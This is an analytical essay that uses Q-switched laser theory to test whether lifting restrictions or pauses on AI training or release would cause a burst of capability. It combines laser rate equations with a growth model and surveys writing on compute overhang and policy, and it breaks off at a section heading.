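# Does lifting restrictions on AI release stored capability in a burst? A comparison with the Q-switched laser

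## The laser, the restrictions and what might be stored

A Q-switched laser stores energy while a switch inside it blocks the light, then releases the energy in one very short pulse. The pulse's peak power can be thousands of times that of the same laser's steady beam. Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) expect restrictions on AI to have a similar effect. They argue that if a government or a company holds progress back for a year, the means of progress keep building up, and progress comes in a rush when the restriction ends. They use the word *overhang* for the amount by which AI capability could rise quickly if developers wanted to raise it and nothing prevented them.

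The laser is a helpful comparison because physicists know what determines the size of its pulse, so we can check whether each part of the laser has a counterpart in AI. The comparison is a way to test the evidence, not a finding about AI, and no established theory of AI progress is based on it.

### How a Q-switched laser works

A laser needs a material, such as a ruby crystal, whose atoms can hold energy for a while. It also needs a pump, often a flash lamp, to lift those atoms into an excited, higher-energy state, and a pair of facing mirrors with the material between them. Light that passes an excited atom can trigger it to release its energy as more light of the same colour, travelling in the same direction, so a weak beam grows as it crosses the material. The mirrors send the beam back through repeatedly. Unexcited atoms absorb the same light, so the beam grows only while excited atoms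 outnumber them. This excess of excited atoms, called the population inversion, is the laser's store of usable energy. Some light also escapes on every round trip, partly through the mirror that lets the beam out. The laser is at its threshold when amplification just balances these losses.

A laser that runs steadily cannot store much energy. When the inversion rises above the threshold, the light grows stronger and reduces the inversion until it falls back to the threshold. Pumping harder makes the beam brighter but barely changes the stored energy.

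Q-switching gets round this by temporarily making the space between the mirrors worse at holding light. (Q stands for the quality factor, a measure of how well that space holds light.) As RP Photonics' *Q Switching* describes the process, the losses start so high that hardly any light can form, and the pump's energy accumulates in the atoms. Then the switch suddenly cuts the losses. Light builds up over hundreds or thousands of round trips from the faint glow that excited atoms give off on their own, peaks when amplification has fallen to the level of the remaining losses, and then dies away. The pulse usually lasts some billionths of a second. Robert Hellwarth and F. J. McClung demonstrated the technique at Hughes Aircraft Company in 1961, about a year after the same laboratory built the first laser, and published their results on "giant" pulses from ruby in 1962.

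The energy a laser can store is limited because excited atoms lose theirs spontaneously after an average time called the upper-state lifetime. Once the blocked period is much longer than that, the atoms lose energy about as fast as the pump replaces it. Most gas and semiconductor lasers store too little energy for Q-switching to be worth using, however good the switch. Blocking also doesn't create any energy. A laser that waits longer than the upper-state lifetime between pulses gives a high peak but less light overall, because more of the pump's energy is wasted. So anyone who expects AI to end up further ahead after a restriction than it would have been without one needs a mechanism that the laser does not have.

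Laser marking has a small version of the problem that worries people about AI. The operator has to interrupt a regular train of pulses while the pump keeps running. Extra energy accumulates, and the first pulse after the break is stronger and shorter than the rest, sometimes strong enough to damage the laser or the object in front of it. RP Photonics suggests lowering the pump power during the break, keeping some of the losses in place for the first few pulses, or draining the surplus in a weak beam before restarting. Counterparts in AI policy might include slowing chip purchases during a pause or raising a limit in steps, but these would be worthwhile only if AI stores something.

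A laser can also be Q-switched passively, without an operator, by an absorbing material that turns transparent once enough energy has built up. A restriction on AI would work similarly if a company dropped it because the gains it held back had become too valuable to forgo. The timing would then depend on how large those gains had grown.

### What a restriction blocks

"Pausing AI" can mean at least three things, and in November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described doing all of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a full stop to AI development as infeasible and undesirable but argued for slowing down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) highlights voluntary steps including pausing model launches, waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research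 on its successors, and delaying the next model's pretraining by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

A limit on public release keeps a model from outside users while its developer can still use it. The stored capability is a finished model, which needs no further training when the limit is lifted. Strictly speaking, this is closer to cavity dumping, another laser technique, than to Q-switching. In a Q-switched laser, the energy is still in the atoms when the switch opens, and the pulse has yet to form. In cavity dumping, the light first builds up to full strength behind closed mirrors, and a fast switch then lets it out within a single round trip. Like that light, a held-back model is already complete before its release.

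A limit on internal use stops a developer from using a finished model to improve the next one, even if customers are already paying for it. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Amodei wants legislation to impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and offers the 14 days as an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found that offer so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. However long the wait, the unused research speed is hard to store, because researchers who work for two weeks without their best tool do not get two extra weeks later. Ideas that the model might have tested can accumulate, but unless that backlog is large and quick to clear, research would probably step up to a faster pace when the wait ends, without a temporary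 burst above that pace.

Training limits come closest to the Q-switch. They prevent a larger model from being built while new chips keep arriving and researchers keep finding better methods in small experiments. Both could go into the first big run after the limits end, but the capability would still have to develop from them, as the laser's light builds up from stored energy. The public might notice nothing in the meantime, because the delay leaves the company's current models on sale, as Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Rojas also reported that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and inference (running finished models) to alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. This is like turning down the laser's pump a little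 while closing the switch.

It also restricted only itself. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay in which Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one company holds back and its rivals don't, the world's best models keep improving, and its later releases may only catch up with them.

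Some restrictions seem to delay AI progress much more than others. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has modelled Anthropic's measures. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he reported that the six-week pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects that this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would set back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the wait recurs with each new model and the delay happens once. Even so, the effect of the six-week delay is surprisingly small. Either research during the delay makes up nearly all the lost time, or a single pretraining run counts for very little in the model. Only the first would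 be a case of storage and release.

### Where the idea of an overhang came from

The term is older than any of these restrictions and at first had nothing to do with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, was using it by December 2008. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky observed that processors of the time ran at about two billion steps a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, yet nobody knew how to make the processors think. Once somebody worked that out, the fast hardware would already be there, and the result could be "a huge, discontinuous jolt".

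Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg turned this into an argument about timing in a talk of October 2010, which Sandberg (2010) summarised in *Why early singularities are softer*. They argued that if programmers find the software for human-level AI early, the first such system will need about the largest computer anyone can afford. There will be little spare capacity for running copies, and growth from that point can go no faster than hardware improves. If the software comes late, hardware will have passed the necessary level long before, so the owners can run many copies, or much faster ones, straight away, and growth will be sudden. In terms of the laser, steady improvement in chips is the pump, the missing software is the block, and finding the software opens the switch. Sandberg also considered slowing the improvement of chips on purpose, and wondered who would want to. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder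 of Skype, made the same point in remarks quoted in *future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011), warning that the first AI might run on a computer several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) faster than it needed.

In all these versions the block is a gap in knowledge, which no regulator could lift. The spare hardware is also for running AI systems, not training them. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) still uses the term this way, defining it as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful systems exists by the time the software does. In *Taboo "Compute Overhang"* (2023), Stein-Perlman asked friends what the phrase meant and got different answers. The most common was that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI, a definition Stein-Perlman thought useless because good enough methods would need very little hardware. The post suggests instead that there is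 a compute overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. A commenter objected that this has little to do with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's use of the term, which concerned the speed of change after human-level AI arrives. The objection is fair, and it is a reason to be careful with older arguments, since a case for a jolt after a scientific discovery does not show that ending a regulation would cause one.

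The meaning that matters for restrictions is the one about training runs. In this sense, a compute overhang consists of chips that exist but that nobody has used for the largest permitted training runs. A chip that serves customers all day still counts if its owner could use it for a bigger run instead. An algorithmic overhang consists of methods, known or easy to find, that nobody has applied at full scale. The phrase "algorithmic overhang" has no clear first use, although the LessWrong wiki entry *Computing Overhang* comes near the idea when it describes new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently than the old ones did. The effects of the two overhangs multiply. If a developer ends a pause with ten times the chips and a method that needs a third of the computation for the same result, its next run can have thirty times the effective compute, meaning computation weighted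 by the efficiency of the software.

### What would count as a burst

If AI seems to leap forward when a restriction ends, the leap may be in what the public can use. Releasing a held-back model produces such a leap almost by definition, and can do so without any change in the pace of research. If the developer was already using the model, the best model in the world is no better after the release than before.

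People usually fear a leap in the rate at which the best models improve. That rate is also the natural match for the laser's power, which is energy per second. But a high rate of improvement does not imply a high level of capability. A developer that stops for a year and then improves at twice its old speed for a year has had a burst, but has only reached the level it would have reached without the pause. Economists would call this catch-up growth, and people disagree about whether to expect it in AI.

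Use and economic effect can follow a different timetable again. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, writes of a "capability overhang" that forms because models improve so quickly, and argues that slower improvement would shrink it. This is close to the reverse of the other meanings. The same pause could add to the stock of unused chips while giving businesses time to catch up with the models they already have. Use can also jump without a new model. Thompson had earlier put the appeal of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, down to changes in Claude Code, the program through which people put the model to work, and not to the release itself. (He has since wavered on how much it matters that the model's own maker builds such a program.)

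So lifting a release ban could suddenly give the public much more capable AI without advancing the frontier. If a training limit were lifted instead, frontier progress could speed up for months before the public saw any of the gains.

The comparison with the laser holds only if inputs keep arriving during the restriction and keep their value until it ends. The restriction must also end quickly compared with the time capability takes to grow, and the burst must use up what feeds it. A laser's pump runs whether or not any light comes out, but an AI company pays for chips partly by selling access to its models, so a long ban on release could reduce its inputs. The last condition could fail in a more worrying way. A laser pulse reduces its own amplification as it grows, while better AI might speed up the research that improves AI.

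The evidence mostly has to answer questions of quantity. How much accumulates because of each kind of restriction, and how much of that is lost before the restriction ends? How fast does the rest turn into better models, wider access or economic change, compared with the path AI would have taken without restrictions?

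## Laser theory: what sets the height of the pulse

A laser without a switch stays close to its threshold because its light responds to a surplus of excited atoms much faster than the pump can build one up. In a typical solid-state laser, an excited atom keeps its energy for 10 to 1,000 microseconds (millionths of a second), while light lasts between the mirrors for only 0.1 to 1 microsecond, according to *Laser Dynamics*, lecture slides from CFEL, a laser research centre in Hamburg. The textbook *Fundamentals of Laser Dynamics* puts the deviations from threshold at several per cent at most, which limits the peak power of a solid-state laser to tens of kilowatts. *Characteristics of giant optical pulsations from ruby* (McClung and Hellwarth, 1963) describes pulses from a laser with a switch, which reached up to 15 megawatts and each lasted less than 30 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

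Blocking the light lets the laser store a large amount of energy, but physicists need two short equations to explain why the pulse reaches 15 megawatts.

### Two equations for the pulse

The simplest case is an ideal four-level laser. Its atoms emit light by dropping from the excited state to a lower state that empties almost at once, so practically none remain there to absorb the light again. The inversion, n, is then just the number of excited atoms, and each new photon (a particle of light) uses up exactly one of them. Let p be the number of photons between the mirrors and n_t the threshold inversion once the switch is open. Let T_c be the cavity lifetime, the average time a photon lasts before it leaves or something absorbs it. Then

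dp/dt = (n/n_t − 1) p/T_c

dn/dt = −(n/n_t) p/T_c

where dp/dt and dn/dt are the rates at which p and n change over time.

Photons disappear at the rate p/T_c. Excited atoms produce new ones at a rate proportional to both the number of photons already present, p, and the inversion, n. Production equals loss when n = n_t, so the production rate must be (n/n_t) p/T_c. The equation for p is production minus loss. The equation for n contains only the production term, with a minus sign, because producing a photon uses up an excited atom.

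Both equations leave out pumping and the spontaneous decay of excited atoms. These processes continue after the switch opens, but they take hundreds of microseconds to change the inversion much, and the pulse ends well before then. Spontaneous emission matters only at the very start, when it supplies the first few photons.

The equations also show why the pulse ends without anyone closing the switch. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Short pulse generation by Q-Switching* describes the laser as "shut off by the pulse itself". As the light grows, it uses up excited atoms faster, which reduces the amplification, an effect called gain saturation. Growth slows towards the end, and the light peaks when n has fallen to n_t. The intense light still between the mirrors goes on using up excited atoms, so the inversion drops below the threshold, amplification no longer makes up for the losses, and the light dies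 away.

### How high the pulse goes

Dividing the equation for p by the equation for n removes time from the problem:

dp/dn = n_t/n − 1

Integrating this from the moment the switch opens, when the inversion is n_i and there is hardly any light, gives

p = n_i − n − n_t ln(n_i/n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula is a piece of bookkeeping. The difference n_i − n is the number of photons the atoms have produced so far, the logarithmic term is the number that have already gone, and p is what remains.

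At the peak, n equals n_t. Writing r for the inversion ratio n_i/n_t, the number of photons between the mirrors at that moment is n_t(r − 1 − ln r). They leave at a rate of one T_c-th of their number per unit of time, so

peak power = (energy of one photon) × n_t(r − 1 − ln r)/T_c

Strictly, this is the total power lost by the light between the mirrors. The laser itself absorbs some of it, but in practical designs most of it usually leaves in the beam.

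Setting p back to zero at the end of the pulse gives 1 − s = exp(−rs), where s is the share of the original inversion that the pulse has used. This equation has no simple solution, but it can be solved numerically, and s depends only on r. Dividing the pulse's energy by its peak power gives its approximate length.

| Inversion ratio r | r − 1 − ln r | Share of inversion extracted | Rough pulse length, in cavity lifetimes |
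|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.09 | 58% | 9.2 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 80% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 94% | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.39 | 99% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 6.70 | over 99.9% | 1.5 |

With the threshold and the cavity lifetime fixed, the second column gives the relative height of the peak, which rises much faster than the store. Going from r = 2 to r = 10 multiplies the store by five and the peak by about 22. This is partly because the pulse extracts a larger share of the store, so its energy goes up about sixfold, and partly because the energy comes out in less than a third of the time. The effect is even stronger close to the threshold, where r − 1 − ln r is roughly half the square of r − 1, so doubling a small excess over the threshold makes the peak four times as high. Far above the threshold, the peak grows almost in proportion to the store.

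The shape of the pulse also depends on r. When r is slightly above 1, the inversion ends about as far below the threshold as it began above it, and the pulse is symmetric. When r is large, the light can grow much faster than it can leave, so the pulse rises steeply. It falls more slowly because the light would take about T_c to drain away even with no amplification left. For the same reason, the pulse can't get much shorter than T_c, however much energy the laser stores.

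In ruby, unlike in a four-level laser, the lower laser level is the ground state. Atoms stay there after emitting, so each emitted photon means one fewer excited atom and one more unexcited atom, and the inversion falls by two. The tutorial *Laser Q-Switching* accounts for this with a factor of two, which halves the peak power for a given inversion and limits the pulse to half of the stored energy. *Generation of Short and Ultra-Short Pulses* (Eichhorn, 2014) includes the same factor in a more general derivation. In both, the peak power still depends on r − 1 − ln r.

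Real lasers follow the theory quite well. *Laser Q-Switching* compares it with measurements on a laser that Robert Byer built at Stanford University from Nd:YAG, a garnet crystal containing neodymium. The exact threshold was unknown and had to be found from the data. Because the delay before the pulse should vary as 1/(r − 1), a plot of one over the measured delay against the energy of the flash lamp should give a straight line that reaches zero at the threshold. It did so at almost exactly 10 joules. With that threshold, the theory matched both the delay and the length of the pulse over the range of the measurements, apart from small discrepancies at the highest energies. The tutorial attributes these to the time the switch took to open and the difficulty of timing very short pulses. In other lasers, the peak kept rising with the pump until a component was damaged.

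Stored energy alone is a poor guide to the peak. In *Theory of the Optimally Coupled Q-Switched Laser*, Degnan (1989) worked through designs for two lasers that each deliver 50 millijoules per pulse. An Nd:YAG laser extracts about 91% of its stored energy in 5.6 nanoseconds, with a peak of 8.9 megawatts. An alexandrite laser, operating at a colour that the crystal amplifies weakly, extracts only 26% and takes 300 nanoseconds, with a peak of 0.16 megawatts. The alexandrite laser has to store about three and a half times as much energy, yet its peak is about 55 times lower. The peak depends on how far the store exceeds the threshold, and a weak amplifier has a high threshold. Degnan's figures imply that the ratio of store to threshold, called the inversion ratio, is about 4.5 for the Nd:YAG laser and 1.6 for the alexandrite one.

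Lowering the losses after switching raises the peak power only up to a point. Lower losses reduce the threshold, which raises r, but they also keep light in the cavity longer. For a given laser, n_t and T_c are inversely proportional, so halving the losses halves the threshold and doubles the cavity lifetime. If the store is fixed and all the light leaves through the output mirror, peak power is highest at r of about 3.5. Improving the mirrors until r reaches 10 would put more light between them at once, but the light would leak out so slowly that the peak power would be about a third lower. Filling a bigger store also raises r, but it doesn't make the light leave more slowly.

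### The delay, and how fast the switch must open

Just after the switch opens there is too little light to affect the inversion, so n stays at n_i and the equation for p becomes simple exponential growth, with p proportional to exp[(r − 1)t/T_c]. The light starts from about one photon. It has to grow by a factor of somewhere between 10^8 and 10^12 before it is as strong as a steady beam would be, which is about where it begins to use up the inversion at a noticeable rate. The natural logarithms of those factors are about 18 and 28, so the build-up time is

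T_b ≈ 25 T_c/(r − 1)

*Laser Q-Switching* gives an uncertainty of 5 for the 25, and Eichhorn gives a value of 22.5. The initial number of photons hardly affects the delay, because a ten-thousandfold range in the required growth changes the delay by only about 20% either way.

In one example, an Nd:YAG laser 60 centimetres long is pumped to three times its threshold, and light lasts about 4 nanoseconds between its mirrors. The pulse takes about 50 nanoseconds to build up and then lasts around 12. In a laser 2 metres long with more reflective mirrors, pumped to only one and a half times its threshold, the pulse takes about 3 microseconds to build up. That is sixty times as long, partly because light lasts longer between the mirrors and partly because the laser is much closer to its threshold.

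How fast the switch must be depends on how long the pulse takes to build up. *Laser Q-Switching* simulates a laser whose losses start 20% above the amplification and fall smoothly to 80% below it. If the fall takes 25 nanoseconds, the pulse arrives just as the losses reach their minimum. At 50 nanoseconds, the pulse arrives a little before the minimum but still uses nearly all of the inversion. If the losses fall over 150 nanoseconds, the light has time to build up while they are still high. The effective inversion ratio when the pulse forms is then only about 1.5, and the pulse uses little more than half of the inversion. The losses continue to fall, drop below the remaining amplification, and let a weak second pulse form. At 250 nanoseconds, there are two distinct pulses, each using half of the original inversion or less.

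Scheps and Myers (1994), in *Performance of a Diode-Pumped Laser Repetitively Q-Switched with a Mechanical Shutter*, tested a slow switch. They put a spinning slotted wheel inside a small Nd:YAG laser, so that the beam could pass only through the slots. With one of their mirrors, the edge of the slot took roughly 5 microseconds to move from where light could begin to build up to where the edge no longer blocked the beam. The pulse took only 2.6 microseconds to build up with that mirror, so it formed while the wheel was still partly in the beam. With their least reflective mirror and the laser pumped to about three times threshold, they measured pulses of 35 nanoseconds, where the theory of an instantaneous switch predicted 14. With the two most reflective mirrors, where the pumping was weak, the theory's predictions were also far off, too high for one and too low for the other. They still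 obtained a peak-power enhancement of more than 300-fold, so a slow switch doesn't necessarily prevent a large pulse.

Making a switch faster than the build-up time has almost no effect on the pulse. The inversion barely changes during the build-up, so if the losses reach their final level before the light becomes strong, the pulse begins from the same r whether the switch took one nanosecond or twenty. Switching can therefore take longer than the pulse itself, as RP Photonics points out. MIT OpenCourseWare gives typical switching times of 10 nanoseconds for switches that apply a voltage to a crystal and 50 nanoseconds for those that use sound waves. Even the slower kind is fast enough for a laser whose pulse takes 3 microseconds to build up.

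A switch that opens and then shuts again can also be too fast. Some early lasers replaced one mirror with a spinning prism that lined up with the other mirror only for an instant on each turn. Koechner (2006), in *Solid-State Laser Engineering*, explains that if the prism turns too quickly, it has passed the aligned position and the losses are rising again by the time the pulse builds up. There is one best speed for a given pump and mirror spacing.

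With a passive switch, a giant pulse forms only if the absorbing material becomes transparent faster than the amplification falls. The strengthening light causes both changes. If the absorber changes faster, the light's growth speeds up. Otherwise growth slows from the start, even though the amplification was high enough for light to begin growing. *Laser Q-Switching* calls this condition the second threshold.

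### What limits the store

With the switch closed, the pump excites atoms at a steady rate R, and each atom loses its energy after an average time τ, the upper-state lifetime. So dn/dt = R − n/τ, and starting from an empty store,

n = Rτ[1 − exp(−t/τ)]

The inversion levels off at Rτ, where the losses cancel the pumping. It reaches 63% of that maximum after one lifetime, 86% after two and 95% after three. A stronger pump raises the maximum, but pumping for longer only brings the inversion closer to it. Extending the pumping from three lifetimes to ten adds less than 5% of the maximum.

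Pumping for longer also wastes a larger share of the energy. After half a lifetime, about 79% of the atoms that the pump has excited are still excited. After one lifetime the figure is 63%, and after three it is 32%. Going from one lifetime to three increases the stored energy by about 50% but takes three times the pump energy.

The lifetime has to be long enough to cover both the wait and the pulse's build-up. It is about 230 microseconds in Nd:YAG and about a millisecond in an ytterbium crystal that Scheps and Myers also tested. In most visible gas lasers and in dye lasers, it is only a few nanoseconds to a few tens of nanoseconds, so the energy would be gone before the light had grown enough to collect it.

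Some energy also escapes as light before the switch opens, because the crystal amplifies spontaneously emitted light on its way out even when no mirror sends it back. This loss gets much worse as more energy is stored, since the amplification rises exponentially with the inversion. The physicist Rüdiger Paschotta, founder of RP Photonics, gives an example with 10 millijoules stored in Nd:YAG. If the pumped region has a radius of 0.1 millimetres, light crossing the crystal once would grow by a factor of more than 10^20, which is impossible in practice. Spreading the same energy over a radius of 1 millimetre reduces the factor to about 1.6. Stray reflections from two facing surfaces can also start the laser early, because the surfaces act as a pair of mirrors. Neodymium crystals also lose a lot of energy without emitting light when a large share of their atoms are excited.

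A switch may also block too little light. Closing it only raises the threshold, and the laser starts to emit light once the inversion reaches that higher threshold. If the losses are five times as large with the switch closed as with it open, r can't get much above 5, however strong the pump or long the wait. *An Engineering Guide To Photoinjectors* (2014), a handbook on electron sources that use such lasers, lists light emitted before and after the main pulse among the drawbacks of imperfect switching. It also lists double pulses caused by too much amplification, so a double pulse isn't always a sign of a slow switch.

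### High peaks, lower averages

Paschotta also simulated a whole cycle of charging and release. A 100-watt pump runs for 200 microseconds and delivers 20 millijoules. About a quarter of that is lost because each photon the laser emits carries less energy than the pump photon that excited the atom. Spontaneous emission causes most of the remaining loss, leaving 9.8 millijoules stored when the switch opens. The laser then releases 8.8 millijoules in a pulse 9.2 nanoseconds long. The pulse's power is nearly a megawatt, about ten thousand times the pump's, although the pulse carries less than half of the energy the pump delivered.

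A peak like this is a poor guide to average output. MIT OpenCourseWare describes a tiny laser with a peak power of 25 kilowatts. Its pulses last 0.27 nanoseconds and come 5,000 times a second, so its average power is about 0.034 watts.

Blocking the light adds no energy, and it lowers the average power because more atoms are excited during the wait than in a steadily running laser, and they lose energy spontaneously. The size of this loss depends on how often the switch opens. Koechner calculated it for an Nd:YAG laser with a constantly running pump. Below about 800 pulses a second, the peak power no longer depends on the pulse rate, because the stored energy reaches its maximum before each pulse. At 800 pulses a second, the gap between pulses is about five lifetimes, so only a fifth of the atoms excited during the gap are still excited at the end. Opening the switch more often loses less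 energy but lowers the peaks, which fall rapidly above 3,000 pulses a second. Above roughly 10,000 pulses a second, the average power approaches that of the same laser without a switch.

### How to recognise a Q-switched process

Eichhorn compares a Q-switched laser to a capacitor (a device that stores electric charge) charged slowly through a large resistance and then discharged quickly through a small one. The comparison is exact for the charging, which follows the same curve as the inversion, but misleading for the release. A capacitor's current is strongest when the circuit closes and weakens from then on, and water behind a sluice gate behaves in much the same way. Many things can be stored and released this way without any of the dynamics of a laser pulse.

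In a Q-switched process, the peak comes after a delay. For most of the delay there is almost no output to observe, even though the switch is fully open and the store is full. The delay is proportional to 1/(r − 1), so it shortens as the store grows, and a long quiet period after switching suggests a store only slightly above the threshold. A finished AI model that reaches everybody on the day of its release has no such delay.

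During the delay, light produces more light, so the output multiplies by the same factor in each equal interval. That factor depends on how far the inversion exceeds the threshold. The light keeps multiplying after the switch has finished opening, whereas output that rises only because somebody is gradually opening a valve stops rising when the valve stops moving.

The pulse stops growing when the inversion falls to the threshold, but it continues draining the inversion after that. A laser that starts at r = 3 ends with an inversion of about 18% of the threshold. Even with the switch left open, it then stays dark until the pump has brought the inversion back above the threshold. A record of the output should therefore show a gap after the peak, with less light than the laser would have given if nobody had blocked it. If the output rises to a higher level and stays there, the cause must be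 a stronger pump or lower losses, because stored energy can't sustain that level once it runs out.

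## Growth theory: what happens to progress when a training pause ends

People argued about AI overhangs for years before anyone wrote equations for them. Those arguments are still useful because they show that the equations need to determine how much a developer accumulates while it can't train and how suddenly the restriction ends.

### Two views of what a pause costs

Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued that a realistic pause would stop developers from training stronger models but not stop chips from improving, because chips have too many other uses for governments to halt work on them. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years. If that continued, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers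 could use the whole improvement to train their next models. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophically misaligned AI lies in jumps of this kind, since people would have little time to see what a new system does wrong and correct it.

Belrose argued that lifting the pause gradually would help only partly, because the hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. Belrose also doubted that governments would manage a gradual lifting, because countries outside the pause would start to catch up and the pressure to drop the restriction quickly would grow. Critics replied that nobody is asking for a pause that ends overnight, since serious proposals treat it as a bridge to lasting regulation. That answers the objection to the proposals, but a government could still end a pause more abruptly than its designers proposed.

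In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a burst occurs only if the restriction ends suddenly and developers can catch up with where they would have been. He described two extremes for catching up. In one, an underlying curve of possible progress keeps rising during the pause, and developers jump back to it as soon as they are allowed to. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year pause delays progress by two years. He placed the truth "somewhere in the middle, but I don't know where".

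He asks how much weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, a model would have been if somebody had trained it in 2018 with the same amount of computation. The disagreement depends on the answer. If the model would have been only a little weaker, then computation accounts for most of the improvement, and a stock of spare chips is nearly enough for catching up after a pause. If it would have been much weaker, developers also need better methods, like those found between 2018 and 2023, and somebody has to find them during the pause.

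Developers also lose experience when they skip intermediate training runs. Stein-Perlman pointed out that a training run of 10^28 calculations would go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 a year earlier, though he didn't know how much better. A pause also interrupts several ways in which AI progress leads to more progress. Better models bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, help with research and generate useful data. A developer that goes without new models for two years loses some of these benefits, so Stein-Perlman considered full catch-up even less realistic than it first looks.

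He thought a sudden end was plausible but far from inevitable. A limit could expire on a set date, a court could strike it down, or a government could panic about a foreign rival. The economist Li Gan has since modelled one reason the danger might grow with time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), two countries agree to pause while their stocks of chips keep growing. At the start, the country that is six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen position. After two years it would need less than six months, because it would have far more computing power to cheat with. Each side then has less time to respond to cheating and has to spend more on watching for it. With the costs and benefits that Gan assumes, the agreement stops being worth keeping after about 19 months. Those values are invented, so the date means little, but the mechanism is sound,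 and it makes a pause harder to maintain as the stock of unused chips grows.

### Training as a flow

To say how fast progress would be after a pause, we need to separate a model that exists from the means of making a better one. A growth model from 2026, which forecasters built to study sudden cuts in a company's computing power, does this in one line. Let T be the speed of a developer's training hardware, in calculations per year. Let S be the efficiency of its software, meaning how much each calculation is worth compared with the same calculation under some older set of methods. Effective compute, E, then grows as

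dE/dt = T × S

Its proportional growth rate, which stands in for the speed of AI progress, is

g = TS/E

In this model, a new method improves only the training done after its discovery. Several earlier models instead multiply all the computation ever used for training by current software efficiency. This is harmless while everything grows smoothly, but it gives a strange result for a pause, because effective compute keeps rising as researchers find better methods, even though nobody has trained anything with them.

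The flow version also simplifies, by treating AI progress as a single endless training run. Developers sometimes continue training an existing model, but they also start from scratch, particularly when they change a model's basic design.

In normal times T and S both grow exponentially, and E settles into growing at the same rate as their product. If something disturbs the balance, g returns to its usual value according to

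dg/dt = g(h − g)

where h is the growth rate of T × S. This follows from the definition of g, because the growth rate of a ratio is the growth rate of the top minus that of the bottom. When g is above h, effective compute grows faster than the inputs that produce it, and so g falls.

A total training pause holds E still. If T and S keep growing, the speed at which E could grow keeps rising. When training restarts, E grows at M times its normal speed. The burst depends entirely on M, the factor by which T × S grew during the pause.

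### A one-year pause

Suppose hardware normally grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and software by 1.0. These are round numbers for illustration. Together they make 1.7 orders of magnitude, so effective compute normally grows about fiftyfold in a year. Now stop all training for a year, and afterwards let both inputs grow at their usual rates again. After t years of renewed training, effective compute is

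E = E₀ × [1 + M(10^(1.7t) − 1)]

where E₀ is its level when the pause began. The results depend heavily on what grew during the year.

| What grew during the pause | Speed when training restarts | Average speed over the next three months | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software | 50 times normal | 4.5 times normal | almost none |
| Software only | 10 times normal | 2.9 times normal | 0.4 years |
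| Hardware only | 5 times normal | 2.3 times normal | 0.6 years |
| Neither | normal | normal | 1 year |

Both of Stein-Perlman's extremes are cases of the same equation. Progress returns almost to its old curve if everything kept growing during the pause, and resumes a year late if nothing did.

Progress runs at 50 times normal speed only briefly. At that speed, effective compute doubles in less than two days, and by then the speed has fallen by about half. It is 3.4 times normal after a month, 1.6 times after three months and 1.2 times after six. No developer could train, test and release a model in two days, so the average speed over a realistic training run is a better guide than the peak. In three months the developer gains 1.9 orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of the usual 0.4, which is an average of nearly five times normal speed. That would be a very noticeable jump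 from one model to the next.

The delay shrinks as the speed falls. It starts at a year and drops to under four months after one month of training, six weeks after three months, and two weeks after six months. It never quite disappears, because the training missed during the pause is never made up. But the missing amount is fixed, and effective compute soon grows so large that the loss hardly matters.

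The same arithmetic helps explain Lifland's estimate that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay sets progress back by only two to three days. In the flow model, if all training stops for six weeks while hardware and software keep growing at the illustrative rates, the remaining delay eight months later is about two and a half days. The close match is partly luck, since Anthropic delayed only pretraining and the full forecasting model has many more parts. But in both models, a short delay can have so little effect because research continues during it.

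Much longer pauses lead to enormous opening speeds, but not to proportionally bigger jumps in the logarithm of effective compute. After a two-year pause in which everything grew, progress would restart at about 2,500 times its normal speed but average 8.5 times normal over the next three months, less than twice the average after a one-year pause.

Belrose gives the example of a 16-fold improvement in chips for the same money. In the flow model, this would make progress restart at 16 times normal speed, which supports the fear of a jump. But a factor of 16 is only 1.2 orders of magnitude, or about eight and a half months of progress at the illustrative rate. If nothing else had grown, developers would come out of a ten-year pause with a burst of progress but still be more than nine years behind the old trend, though it's doubtful that trend would have lasted ten years anyway. To nearly catch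 up, they would also need many more chips and much better software.

The table leaves out the effect of lost experience. As a rough estimate, if a developer that had skipped a generation of models wasted half the computation in its first big run, it would lose 0.3 orders of magnitude, or about two months. That would weaken the burst after a one-year pause but not prevent it. An inexperienced team might do much worse, and a run that fails outright could set it back by as many months as the run took.

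### Would hardware and software really keep growing?

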